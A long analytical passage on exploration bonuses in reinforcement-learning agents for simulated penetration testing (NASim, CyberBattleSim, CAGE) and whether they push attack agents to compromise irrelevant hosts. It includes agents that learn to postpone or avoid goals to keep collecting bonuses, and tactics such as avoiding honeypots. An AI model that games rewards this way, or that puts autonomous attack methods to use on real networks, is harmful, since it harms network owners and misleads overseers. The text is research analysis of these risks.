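| No target yet | 0.9 | 5.3 | 0 | 5 |
| Target 5 steps ahead | 0.9 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Target 13 steps ahead | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Target 5 steps ahead | 0.99 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2 |

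A distant target does little to discourage detours, because the agent discounts it so heavily that a short delay hardly matters. A high discount factor also does little to discourage them, because the agent values the target highly but loses very little by reaching it later.

The same bonus can therefore be too large at one stage of training and harmless at another. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) similarly argues that the best balance between exploring and collecting known rewards can shift as the agent improves, so a constant bonus weight may be wrong for much of training.

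The example leaves out several things that would change the answer. In NASim, the agent can exploit a host without scanning its services, as long as it has discovered the host, can reach it, and the host runs the right service and operating system. On a fixed network, the agent can learn which exploit works and skip the scan. With no target in sight, the detour is then worthwhile for 11 visits instead of five. If the agent picks the right exploit by luck on its first visit, the detour is worthwhile even with the target five steps ahead, because it gains 7.0 and loses only 5.9 by delaying the target one step.

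Unreliable exploits, by contrast, make detours less rewarding. If the exploit succeeds half the time and the agent earns the bonus only on success, the first detour gains about 2.3, and later ones produce a loss. (A curiosity bonus differs because it can also reward failed attempts.) The example also leaves out action penalties on the route to the target. If each action on that route carries a penalty of 1, the detour delays those penalties too, which reduces the loss from delay from 11.2 to about 10.3.

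The kind of count matters more than any of these factors. With an episodic count, a detour that is worth taking once remains worth taking in later episodes. With whole-state counts, the bonus can stay at 10 long after the fifth visit. The example also assumes that the detour reveals nothing else, but a compromised host may give access to a target or to other machines with their own bonuses.

### Postponing the target

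In many simulators, the episode ends when the agent has compromised all the targets, so the agent has to choose between finishing now and collecting more bonuses first. If the episode continued, it could compromise the targets and then collect the other bonuses.

Detours are more attractive when reaching the target ends the episode. In the example with the target five steps ahead, the bonus then has to exceed 16.6 for the detour to be worthwhile. If the agent could make the same detour after reaching the target, the bonus would have to exceed 30.7 for it to be worth making first.

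At the last step of an episode, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues sets the value of the agent's action to the immediate task reward plus the immediate bonus, with nothing added for later bonuses. The agent therefore loses all further bonuses by finishing, though the discount factor of 0.9 limits how long it should delay finishing to collect them.

The limit is easy to work out if many fresh hosts are available. Each first detour gains 5.3 and takes two steps, which multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 0.81. If a target currently counts as $T$, making $m$ detours before going to it changes the total by

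$$\left(\frac{5.3}{0.19} - T\right)\left(1 - 0.81^m\right)$$

The sign doesn't depend on $m$, so if $T$ is above 27.9, the agent should go to the target no matter how many fresh hosts it could compromise instead. A target worth 100 meets this condition if it is at most 12 steps away.

At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to about 298, so a target worth 100 can't pass it at any distance. Even an agent one action away from compromising the target would do better to visit all 13 worthless hosts first, if it could reach them and had never compromised them. With a lifetime count per host, the incentive would end after two visits to each, but with an episodic count it would persist in every episode.

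Discount factors this high are common. Hassan and colleagues used 0.99, although their agents had no exploration bonus. Burda and colleagues' best agents used 0.999 for game rewards, so a two-step delay reduced a reward of 100 by only 0.2. These agents' bonuses carried over from one game to the next, so finishing a game didn't forfeit them.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, call this behaviour procrastination and measured it in a small maze. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An episodic bonus of $\alpha/n$ rewards the agent for each position, where $n$ counts visits. An agent about to reach the goal gains by standing still for one more step if

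$$\frac{\alpha}{n+1} > 1 - \gamma$$

With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, this holds until the fourth visit to a position. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it never holds, though a more distant goal reduces the loss from delay.

Forbes and colleagues compared the bonus with a corrected version that cancels the agent's accumulated bonuses at the end of each episode, so the agent gains nothing overall by postponing the goal. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, where each episode was limited to 640 steps.

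| Setting | Ordinary bonus | Corrected bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |
| α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 634.8 |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | 62.0 | 51.2 | 634.8 |

Where the formula predicts little stalling, the ordinary bonus added about one step. In the other settings, episodes with it were 17% and 21% longer than with the corrected bonus. It was still much better than none there, because agents without a bonus never learned the task. The figures seem to come from one training run per setting, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

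A much larger bonus can stop an agent from finishing at all. In another test, Forbes and colleagues gave agents a random network distillation bonus, multiplied by 1,000, on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. Agents without the bonus learned to reach the goal, but those with it kept exploring instead. The researchers chose this setting to make the bonus harmful, so the result is little evidence of how typical bonuses behave.

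Penalties, unlike bonuses, can discourage an agent from exploring. In the simulator of Hassan and colleagues, the agent can end the episode at any time. When all the defences are active, an untrained agent incurs heavy penalties before it reaches any sensitive host, so it has an incentive to stop early. In the example above, a detour without a bonus loses 3.7, while stopping loses nothing. A bonus could keep such an agent going long enough to find a target, though some of the additional attacks would fall on irrelevant hosts.

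### From incentive to behaviour

An agent won't necessarily learn to take a detour that increases its total reward. Five rewarding visits are very few to learn from. Hassan and colleagues trained on 128 simulated networks at once and took eight steps in each before updating the policy. If agents trained this way shared a lifetime count, they could use up all five rewarding visits to a host before the first update. Burda and colleagues similarly note that a policy has to learn to exploit bonuses before they disappear.

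Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) give this objection some theoretical support in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works, leaving only the task reward. They warn that a bonus that persists may bias the trained policy. This warning applies to episodic counts and to the part of a curiosity bonus that comes from unreliable exploits.

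However, an agent may keep acting on a bonus after it has shrunk. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus for reaching a new area persists in the agent's estimates of its actions' value. Suppose the agent treats the whole detour as one choice, starts with an estimate of 0, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. The detour loses reward from the sixth visit onwards, but the estimate stays positive until the twelfth, so the agent makes seven detours that lose reward.

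Zhou and colleagues' algorithm reduces this lag by recalculating the bonus each time it trains on a past step. It stores the task reward for each of up to 300,000 steps, but not the bonus, so the large bonuses from early training don't remain in its memory. The neural network's estimates still need time to fall, though.

The number of hosts also weakens the objection that five visits to each are too few. With 13 worthless hosts, an agent can make 65 detours that raise its total reward, and with 148 it can make 740. A neural network can apply what it learns about one host to others, so these detours could teach it that compromising new machines increases reward.

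The maze experiment of Forbes and colleagues is more direct evidence that training can lead agents to act on the incentive. Their agents took longer routes, mostly in the settings where the formula predicted it. But their bonus was episodic, so the incentive never faded. The premise is much less certain for a lifetime bonus. What happens when the designer removes the bonus is a separate question.

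### Which hosts are irrelevant

The argument also depends on what "irrelevant" means. An agent often can't know that a host is irrelevant to its objective until it has investigated it, so it is fairer to judge an action by the value of the information it could provide. An action is necessary search if an agent with the same knowledge and no bonus could expect to earn more reward by taking it. A compromise adds nothing if it fails this test and doesn't advance the attack.

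It is reasonable for an agent to compromise a server that looks like the gateway to a target, even if the server turns out to be irrelevant. On a fixed network, that justification no longer holds in the next episode, because the agent has already found that the server leads nowhere. Simon, Libin and Mees generate a new network for every episode, with different hosts and services, so a promising server can be worth checking each time.

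A scan is usually easier to justify as necessary than a compromise. Suppose one of four machines, each equally likely, is a target that gives a reward of 100, and an exploit that always gives root access carries a penalty of 3. An agent that attacks the machines in turn compromises an average of 1.5 worthless ones before it finds the target, and its expected discounted reward is 79.2. If a scan with a penalty of 1 shows which machine is the target, the expected reward rises to 86.3. Counting every touch of an off-objective host as a failure would penalise this better strategy, because the scan touches those hosts even though it saves the agent from compromising them.

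Relevance should be judged one episode at a time, because an agent may alternate between equivalent routes. If either of two servers leads to the target with the same effort, the agent can use a different one in each episode without wasting anything. A bonus based on a lifetime count encourages this. After nine compromises of the first server, compromising it again earns 3.2, while compromising the other for the first time earns 10. Over the whole of training, the agent compromises both, but in each episode it compromises only the one it needs. Even compromising both in a single episode can be reasonable if the agent gains limited access to one server, fails to get any further, and switches to the other.

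Compromising a honeypot is worse than compromising an irrelevant host. In the network of Zhou and colleagues, it incurs a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. With the bonus and costs from the detour example, the first compromise would have a net reward of −84.7, so an agent that knew about the penalty would avoid it. An agent that doesn't know may be drawn to the honeypot because it is unfamiliar. In simulation, the agent learns from this mistake what to avoid, but in a real test the mistake could reveal the attack. The penalty doesn't apply to scans, so a bonus can still make scanning the honeypot worthwhile.

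Whether a host is relevant also depends on what the client wants. Yang and Liu used a separate reward for footholds, so compromising another office computer is part of the task in their setup. The same compromise adds nothing if the client only wants to know whether an intruder could reach one particular database.

### Agents that explore at random

An agent without a bonus also compromises irrelevant hosts while it learns. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes *undirected* exploration, which picks actions at random, from *directed* exploration, which uses what the agent has learned, such as visit counts. Directed methods usually do better, according to the survey.

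NASim's random agent took 1,061 steps on average to reach both targets on the 16-host benchmark. Suppose it can reach a worthless host for the second half of that time, and one exploit works on the host half the time. The agent then has about a 75% chance of compromising the host, or 89% if the exploit works 80% of the time. By the time a random agent finds the targets, it has probably broken into most of the vulnerable machines it can reach. If a bonus helps an agent find the targets sooner, that agent could compromise fewer irrelevant hosts over all of training.

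Random exploration works better in these networks than in some other tasks. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) uses the expected time that a random walk takes to visit every state to measure how hard it is to find a reward. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that this time grows exponentially along a chain of states when the agent prefers to move back towards the start and only occasionally acts at random. If one action in ten is random, and half of those go the right way, moving four places along the chain takes about 153,000 steps on average.

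In NASim, a host stays compromised until the end of the episode, so a bad action doesn't undo the agent's progress. On the five benchmarks described earlier, the random agent took on average about five to nine steps per possible action to reach the goal, with no sign of exponential growth. The case for a bonus is therefore weaker than in a task where random exploration fails completely.

Agents with and without the bonus learn different things from compromising an irrelevant host. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* includes a method without the bonus, *epsilon-greedy* exploration, which is the occasional random choice described earlier for deep Q-networks. When an agent using this method happens to take the detour from the example, it loses 3.7 and lowers its estimate of the detour's value. An agent with the bonus gains 5.3 the first time, so it raises its estimate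 and has a reason to take the detour again.

A designer can also use counts without adding them to the reward. The same study tested *upper confidence bound* selection, which chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken it by step $t$, and $c$ sets the strength of exploration. The second term favours rarely used actions, including attacks on irrelevant hosts, but it affects only the choice of action. The agent still learns $Q$ from the task reward, so the cost of a useless compromise lowers its estimate as it would under random exploration. Because $\ln t$ keeps growing, though, the agent will occasionally retry even actions that it has good reason to think are useless.

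## Whether the effect outlasts training

An agent that breaks into irrelevant hosts during training won't necessarily do so in a real penetration test. That depends on whether the agent is still learning when it reaches the real network, and on what the last part of its training rewarded.

### Practice, finished policies and live learning

A detour in a simulator harms no real host. It uses computing time, and otherwise matters only through its effect on the trained policy.

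A developer can then freeze that policy and run it on a real network with the bonus switched off. Rewards only affect how training adjusts the policy, so switching off the bonus doesn't change its behavior or remove any detours it learned.

A frozen PPO policy can also act on irrelevant hosts by chance, because it still samples its actions at random. If it gives useless actions a total probability of 1% at every step, a 300-step test will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Always choosing the most probable action avoids this. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues tested one of their agents both ways and got better results without the randomness.

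The argument applies most directly to an agent that keeps learning on a live network with the bonus on. Unless its counts or models carry over from the simulator, every host is new to it, and compromising any of them earns the full bonus. A real network also doesn't reset between episodes, so a bonus that shrinks with repetition offers little protection, because the first compromise already affects a working computer.

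Most current agents learn too slowly for this to happen within one test. The agents in the work of Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues collect at least 32,768 steps of experience across 1,024 simulated networks before each policy update. Simon, Libin and Mees describe learning directly in real environments as an unsolved challenge, partly because agents need so much experience and partly because resetting the machines takes time.

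An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment needs much less experience. Caron and colleagues trained such an agent mostly on simulated sequences of actions, with a bonus for the information each action should provide. In a noisy version of a task where a car must get out of a valley, it reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs, whereas an ordinary PPO agent with the same bonus never did. A planning agent like this could plausibly act on a bonus during a single penetration test.

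### How the incentive fades

A bonus based on a lifetime count shrinks as a host becomes familiar, and one based on prediction error shrinks where outcomes are predictable. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tracked the average bonus while agents trained on procedurally generated mazes of twelve rooms. The count-based, curiosity and random-network bonuses fell to very low values early in training. Only their impact-driven bonus was still substantial after 100 million frames.

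A designer can also reduce the weight of the bonus over time. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed and shrinking weights on generated mazes. One of their schedules sets the weight at step $t$ to

$$w_t = w_{\text{end}} + \frac{w_{\text{start}} - w_{\text{end}}}{\left(1 + e^{-8(1 - t/F)}\right)^{20}}$$

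where $F$ is the planned length of training. With a final weight of one hundredth of the starting weight, the weight stays high for the first half of training and then drops quickly.

| Share of training completed | Weight, relative to $w_{\text{start}}$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 25% | 95% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

Suppose an agent earns an episodic bonus of 10 for compromising a worthless host, with the same action costs as in the earlier detour example. When no target is in sight, the detour is worthwhile only while the bonus exceeds about 4.1. Under this schedule, the bonus drops below that level after about 62% of training, so the agent has the remaining 38% to unlearn the detour.

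Andres and colleagues also tested an adaptive schedule, which lowers the weight whenever the agent's latest experience earns a smaller bonus than its past average. The table shows how many steps, in millions, agents needed to reach the best achievable average score in a maze where they had to find a key, unlock a room and pick up a ball. Each figure comes from three runs.

| Bonus | Fixed weight | Scheduled decay | Adaptive decay |
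|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | Not within 30 | 22.9 | Not within 30 |
| Random network distillation | 10.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Impact-driven | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Shrinking the bonus weight during training helped in most comparisons, though the adaptive schedule made the impact-driven agent fail in one maze it had solved with a fixed weight. The count-based agent's late success is the most suggestive result. If the schedule covered all 30 million steps, the weight had dropped to about 7% of its starting value by the time the agent mastered the task.

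The same experiments also provide evidence that a constant bonus can be harmless. The reward in these mazes shrinks the longer the agent takes, so a policy that still included detours would score below the maximum. The impact-driven agent, whose bonus had a fixed weight, still reached the best achievable average in all five mazes. The reward for speed was enough to remove the detours even though the bonus remained.

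### Conditions for an unbiased final policy

If the bonus's weight reaches exactly zero, the last phase of training optimises only the extrinsic reward. Otherwise, the result depends on how small the bonus becomes compared with the extrinsic reward lost by taking a detour.

A simple bound makes this precise. If a bonus is never negative and never exceeds $b$ per step, it adds at most $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of any policy. It therefore can't make a worse policy come out ahead of the best one if

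$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} < \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in extrinsic value between them. Without a bonus, the detour in the earlier example loses 3.7 at a discount factor of 0.9, so any bonus below 0.37 is safe. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 0.04. The bound is cautious, since it allows for the agent earning the maximum bonus at every step. But if the detour loses nothing, no positive bonus is safe.

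Caron and colleagues prove that an information-gain bonus shrinks to zero, leaving only the task reward, if the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the true environment and its experience can distinguish that environment from the alternatives. The proof also assumes that each new state is a fixed function of the last state and action plus random noise of constant size. An exploit that either works or fails doesn't fit that description, but the same reasoning applies to it. The table compares three bonuses for an exploit that works half the time, assuming that half the attempts so far succeeded and that the agent initially considered every success rate equally likely.

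| Bonus | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Information gain | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Prediction error on the compromised entry | about 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scales differ, so only the changes along each row are comparable. Caron and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the noisy valley task, where the information bonus fell towards zero while prediction error levelled off well above zero.

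The theorem describes a limit, which can take a very long time to approach. For smooth, continuous environments, Caron and colleagues give a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the amount of experience, $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. Halving the bonus takes 16 times as much experience if $d/\alpha$ is 2, and 4,096 times as much if it is 10. Network states are discrete, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they show why a bonus that vanishes in theory can still be present when training ends.

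Lidayan and colleagues prove a result for bonuses of a different form. The designer defines a score $\phi$ for everything the agent has experienced so far, and the bonus at step $t$ is

$$\gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's history up to that step. If the score never decreases and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, the best policy for the combined reward is also nearly the best for the task.

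In one example, an agent chose among 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. An agent whose bonus depended on how many different levers it had tried explored more of them than it would have without a bonus, then settled on the correct one. Another agent earned a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls. It kept switching between the correct lever and the others because it could earn that bonus forever.

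On a fixed network, the number of different hosts the agent has ever compromised would be a suitable score, since it can't decrease or exceed the number of hosts. A count that resets every episode isn't suitable, because it can decrease.

### How a detour can survive training

A bonus that persists can change which policy is best. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* points out that this can happen with any weight above zero, and that earlier work usually kept the weight fixed throughout training. In the Atari game James Bond, an agent with a random-network bonus did substantially worse than the same algorithm without one. Lidayan and colleagues saw a more extreme case in the valley task when they rewarded the car for its distance from the lowest point. The bonus helped at first, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the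 bonus.

Training may also stop too soon. In the easiest maze that Andres and colleagues used, the impact-driven agent with scheduled decay reached 95% of the best score after 2.1 million steps but needed 5.2 million to reach the best score. A developer who stopped at 95% would have kept a somewhat inefficient policy. The bonus didn't necessarily cause the inefficiency, since an agent without one can also be slow to perfect its route.

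The extrinsic reward may give the agent no reason to drop a detour. If actions carry no penalty and the discount factor is 1, every policy that reaches the targets before the step limit earns the same total extrinsic reward. An agent that learned to break into four office computers on the way would therefore gain nothing by stopping, even after the bonus reaches zero. If the bonus's weight instead levels off at 1% of its starting value, a bonus that began at 10 still adds 0.1, so the detour earns more than the direct route.

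A discount factor just below 1 discourages detours only slightly. At 0.995, which Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues used for most of their agents, a two-step delay reduces a target's value by 1%. Their simulator discourages detours more strongly by also subtracting 1 for each scan and 3 for each exploit. A reward that counts only the targets lacks these penalties.

### Networks that change every episode

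On a fixed network, the agent eventually runs out of unfamiliar hosts. Two recent simulators generate new networks throughout training, so an agent trained in them may not run out.

StochNASim, the simulator that Simon, Libin and Mees built on NASim, creates a network of five to eight hosts for every episode. It draws a new operating system and new services and processes for each host. The subnets follow NASim's usual layout, and the generator ensures a route to both targets.

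Simon, Libin and Mees tested whether this variety helps by training one group of agents on new networks and another on four fixed networks in rotation. The agents trained on four networks averaged 195 on them but failed on 100 new ones. The other group scored 167 on both its training networks and the new ones. With only four fixed networks, scanning a given host always returns the same result, so an agent can memorise a sequence of actions without learning how to use scan results.

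A client's network will differ from any network in the simulator, so a memorised route is of little use in a real test. Agents trained on changing networks are therefore the most likely to be useful, and an exploration bonus is least likely to fade during that kind of training.

Training on varied networks doesn't prevent every fixed habit. Most of the agents did best on networks of seven hosts. Simon, Libin and Mees attribute this to the seventh host's predictable position, which let agents treat it as a likely target. These agents never had an exploration bonus, but on a network with a different layout, the same habit could still lead them to an irrelevant machine.

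NASimJax, the faster simulator from Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, also varies the layout. It distributes 16, 26 or 40 hosts at random among the subnets, then draws each host's operating system, weaknesses and chance of being a target. It also randomizes which subnets can communicate. Some subnets may be unreachable, so the number of hosts the agent can attack varies even when the total is fixed. A final check adds weaknesses where needed to make every network solvable.

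Agents trained on sparsely connected networks generalised best at the two larger sizes, even to networks denser than any they had trained on. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues think the sparse networks act as a curriculum, because many of them need only short attacks. The method of choosing training networks also mattered. Domain randomisation draws a new network for every episode, while prioritised level replay often returns to earlier networks where the agent still has much to learn. Agents with memory that trained on the densest 26-host networks solved about 19% of test networks under domain randomisation and more than 90% under the replay methods.

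Neither group tested an exploration bonus, so we can only infer its effect in these simulators. That effect depends largely on what the bonus measures. StochNASim has two operating systems, two services and two processes. If each host runs one service and one process, there are eight kinds of host and up to $8^8$, or about 17 million, ways to configure a network of eight. Training lasted five million steps, or 250,000 episodes at 20 steps each, so most eight-host networks would still be new to the agent at the end.

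If the bonus instead depended on how many times the agent had compromised each kind of host over all of training, it would fall to 1/250 of its original size. This assumes that the agent compromises two hosts in each of those episodes, which comes to an average of 62,500 compromises for each kind.

The same contrast arises between a bonus computed from the agent's latest observation and one computed from its memory. In both simulators, an observation shows only the result of the last action, and such results soon repeat. But the most successful agents in StochNASim and the agents in NASimJax also received a running record of everything they had found in the episode. If the designer computes the bonus from that record, its input covers the whole network and will keep producing new combinations. Raileanu and Rocktäschel's agents saw only a small area of each maze at a time, which may be why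 most bonuses faded there even though the agents kept getting new mazes.

A curiosity bonus would probably last, but mainly for scans, because their results stay unpredictable on new networks. If both services in StochNASim are equally common, the average squared error on the two service entries stays at 0.5. Exploits there succeed 90% of the time, so once the agent knows that an exploit fits the host, the error on the compromised entry stays at only 0.09. The reward penalty for an exploit is also three times that for a scan. The agent would therefore have more lasting incentive to scan irrelevant hosts than to compromise them.

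New networks also undermine the guarantee from Lidayan and colleagues. If every episode supplies new hosts, the number of different hosts an agent has compromised has no practical upper limit, so a bonus based on that number need not disappear. Counting kinds of host instead of individual hosts would restore the limit. Replay would also help, though less, because at least half of the replay agents' training episodes in NASimJax reuse stored networks, where even a bonus tied to exact configurations would shrink.

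We can't tell from the published results how direct the resulting attacks are. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues measured how many networks their agents solved within the step limit. An agent that broke into every reachable host before the last target would score as well as one that took the shortest route.

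## What experiments show about which hosts are compromised

To find out whether a bonus leads trained agents to attack irrelevant hosts, researchers would have to count the irrelevant hosts that agents compromise with and without the bonus, because success rates and total rewards don't show which hosts were compromised. Literature searches found no study that does this, though one may exist. The closest is an experiment on a simulated power network, which compared how many hosts agents held with and without curiosity but didn't record which ones.

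### Curiosity on a simulated power network

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An Intelligent Penetration Strategy for Power System Networks Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted CyberBattleSim to resemble a power company's computer network. The network has 20 nodes, the simulator's term for hosts. The attacker starts on one node at the edge. The others are nine station web servers, nine nodes that control equipment at those stations, and the PI server, which stores the control centre's operating data. The attacker can move from the web servers to the control nodes or the PI server.

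Their agent is a deep Q-network with the five additions Zhou and colleagues used in 2021: a curiosity module, a noisy network, soft Q-learning, prioritised replay and a duelling network. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they also removed the additions one at a time. They ran each trained agent for 500 episodes in which it always chose the action with the highest estimated value, so the results describe the behaviour of the finished policy.

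With all five additions, the agent held 26% of the nodes at the end of an episode, or about 5.2 of the 20. Without curiosity it held 21%, or about 4.2. Curiosity also reduced the average number of steps to the first control node from 150 to 98 and raised the average reward from 6,150 to 7,150.

Li and colleagues also tested an agent with neither curiosity nor soft Q-learning, so the table shows what curiosity adds with and without soft Q-learning. All four agents in the table have the other three additions.

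| Agent | Nodes held, of 20 | Steps to first control node | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 145 | 6,200 |
| Soft Q-learning only | 4.2 | 150 | 6,150 |
| Curiosity only | 4.4 | 135 | 6,400 |
| Both | 5.2 | 98 | 7,150 |

Curiosity added one node when the agent also had soft Q-learning and 0.6 of a node when it didn't. The ablation includes only averages, but Li and colleagues report standard deviations over 20 training runs for two of the agents. These were 3 percentage points for the agent with both additions and 4 for the agent with neither. If the other agents varied about as much over as many runs, the gap between 21% and 26% is unlikely to be due to chance.

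The paper's abstract describes curiosity and soft Q-learning as the most important additions, but the agent held fewer nodes without the noisy network (3.6) or prioritised replay (3.8) than without either of those two. Prioritised replay does not reward novelty and only changes which past steps the agent trains on, yet removing it lowered the count by 1.4 nodes. An agent may therefore hold more nodes simply because it has learned its task better.

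### What the extra node could be

In this simulation, the task itself rewards the agent for taking ordinary nodes, with 100 points for each and 1,000 for the PI server. The agent loses 10 points for a scan, 15 for listing a node's weaknesses, and 20 for using stolen credentials. If it needs one of each to take an ordinary node, it still gains 55 points without any bonus. Like the built-in host rewards in other simulators, this makes nearly every node part of the objective, and Li and colleagues count wider compromise as success.

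The reported results don't identify the extra node that the agent with curiosity gained. It may have been the PI server, the most valuable target. If each node is rewarded only once, the PI server adds 1,000 to the reward, which is exactly the difference between the two agents, while an ordinary node adds at most 100. Stopping to break into irrelevant nodes should also have delayed the agent with curiosity, but it reached the first control node 52 steps sooner than the other agent. It could still have taken irrelevant nodes afterwards.

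The reward figures are too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion, though. If each node were rewarded only once, an agent that captured all 20 would score 2,900 before deductions, but the agent with curiosity held about five nodes and averaged 7,150. The curiosity bonus can't explain the excess, because agents without one also scored above 6,000.

Repeated captures don't seem to explain it either. The simulator's optional defender has a 2% chance at each step of resetting a random node, and the attacker might earn the reward again by retaking it. Over 1,000 steps, the defender would reset each node about once. An agent that captured every node and retook each one would earn 5,800, still short of 7,150. Another possibility is a sign error. The paper's table of settings lists the attacker's costs as positive numbers and the defender's as negative. If the program added the attacker's costs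 instead of subtracting them, the agent would have earned 10 to 20 points for each action with a listed cost, whether or not the action was useful.

The episode length is also unclear. Li and colleagues give a limit of 100 steps in their settings and their description of the attacker, but describe training as 100 iterations of 1,000 steps. No agent could average 150 steps to its first control node with a limit of 100, so the tests probably allowed 1,000. The settings also list 1,000 episodes, so someone may have swapped the step limit and the number of episodes.

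These problems affect the node counts less than the rewards. Curiosity probably helped this agent compromise about one more node in a task that rewarded compromising nodes. This result does not show whether the agent would compromise an extra node that had no value.

### How added rewards changed a defender's priorities

Better evidence on which hosts are affected comes from agents that defend networks. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis tested curiosity in 2023 but reported only scores. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026), they also counted compromised hosts. They compared sparse rewards, which depend only on a few clearly good or bad outcomes, with dense rewards, which add up many smaller penalties.

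Bates and colleagues' simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, used networks of 2 to 50 nodes arranged in a line. A scripted attacker entered at a fixed node and tried to take over as many nodes as possible, and its attacks never failed. The defender could scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy. For each combination of reward, network size and order of moves, they trained 25 agents and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

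Standard scores can leave out a node that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step. Bates and colleagues therefore checked the network during and at the end of each step and used the larger number of compromised nodes. The table shows the averages for agents trained with PPO when decoys were available.

| Reward at each step | Compromised nodes, all network sizes | Compromised nodes, 50-node network |
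|---|---|---|
| +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| +1 if no node is compromised | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| −1 for each compromised node | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| −1 for each compromised node, plus action penalties | 6.2 | 16.1 |
| −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.3 | 26.8 |

The dense rewards did worse even though they contain more information about the state of the network, and their negative sign wasn't the main reason. Bates and colleagues tested a dense reward of +1 for each uncompromised node on a 10-node network where the attacker moved first. The average number of compromised nodes was 1.64, compared with 1.82 for the negative version and 0.90 for the sparse reward of +1.

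A second comparison used MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge with the same 13 hosts. The attacker must pass from the user subnet through the enterprise subnet to disrupt the operational server. One group of defenders trained with the challenge's default reward. Another group received 1 point for each step in which no host was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet. The table shows how often each event happened per episode, on average.

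| Event | Sparse reward | Default reward |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access to a user host | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Privileged access to an enterprise host | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruption of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

With the sparse reward, about 93% of the attacker's privileged access was on user hosts, which are the least sensitive. The attacker got into enterprise hosts about 17 times as often with the default reward as with the sparse one.

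The default reward's penalties help to explain this. It subtracts 1 whenever the defender restores a host, 1 per step for a compromised enterprise host, and 0.1 per step for a compromised user host. Restoring a user host therefore increases the total reward only if the host would otherwise have stayed compromised for more than ten steps. Defenders trained with these penalties used 57 of their 86 restorations on enterprise hosts and 16 on user hosts. Defenders trained with the sparse reward used 63 of 66 on user hosts, which kept the attacker from getting further. They also restored fewer hosts overall, although their reward did not penalize restoring hosts.

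However, the attacker disrupted the server about one-ninth as often under the default reward. Bates and colleagues suggest that better-tuned training might remove this difference, or that giving up enterprise hosts might be the best way to protect the server if nothing else matters. They consider that sacrifice unacceptable in a real network.

The simulator's usual score would not have shown any of this. On it, agents with the default reward averaged −0.99 per step and those with the sparse reward averaged −1.37, so the default reward looks better. An attack agent's total reward could likewise hide a change in which hosts it compromises.

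Added rewards don't always alter behaviour this much. In the 2023 study, Bates and colleagues also gave defenders an extra 0.1 or 1 point for every step without a penalty. An agent might have exploited this by not looking for compromised hosts, but the researchers saw no sign of that. Against the direct attacker, the average score over 100 steps was −15.5 with the small reward, −15.8 with the large one and −16.0 with neither. The differences were not statistically significant.

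The success of sparse rewards probably doesn't carry over to attackers. A defender starts each episode with a clean or nearly clean network, so it can earn a reward for keeping the network clean immediately. An attacker starts far from its target, more like the defenders that received a signal only when every node had been compromised, which performed worst. The dense rewards in this study were also permanent, whereas many exploration bonuses fade. The method of counting affected hosts by type does carry over, since small fixed rewards can change which hosts are exposed without much effect on the score.

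### Learning to avoid unneeded steps

The attacker in *The MAL Simulator* lost 1 point for every unrewarded step, which gave it an explicit incentive to avoid unnecessary steps. The paper based its simulation on an emulated network of 37 machines. It trained the attacker on 15 variants of this network and tested it on another 15. Each variant used a different subset of the machines and had about 800 possible attack steps. An episode ended when the attacker had taken every rewarded step.

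The table compares its average total reward on the unseen networks with those of three simple search methods.

| Attacker | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Trained with PPO | −301 |
| Breadth-first search | −717 |
| Random search | −736 |
| Depth-first search | −797 |

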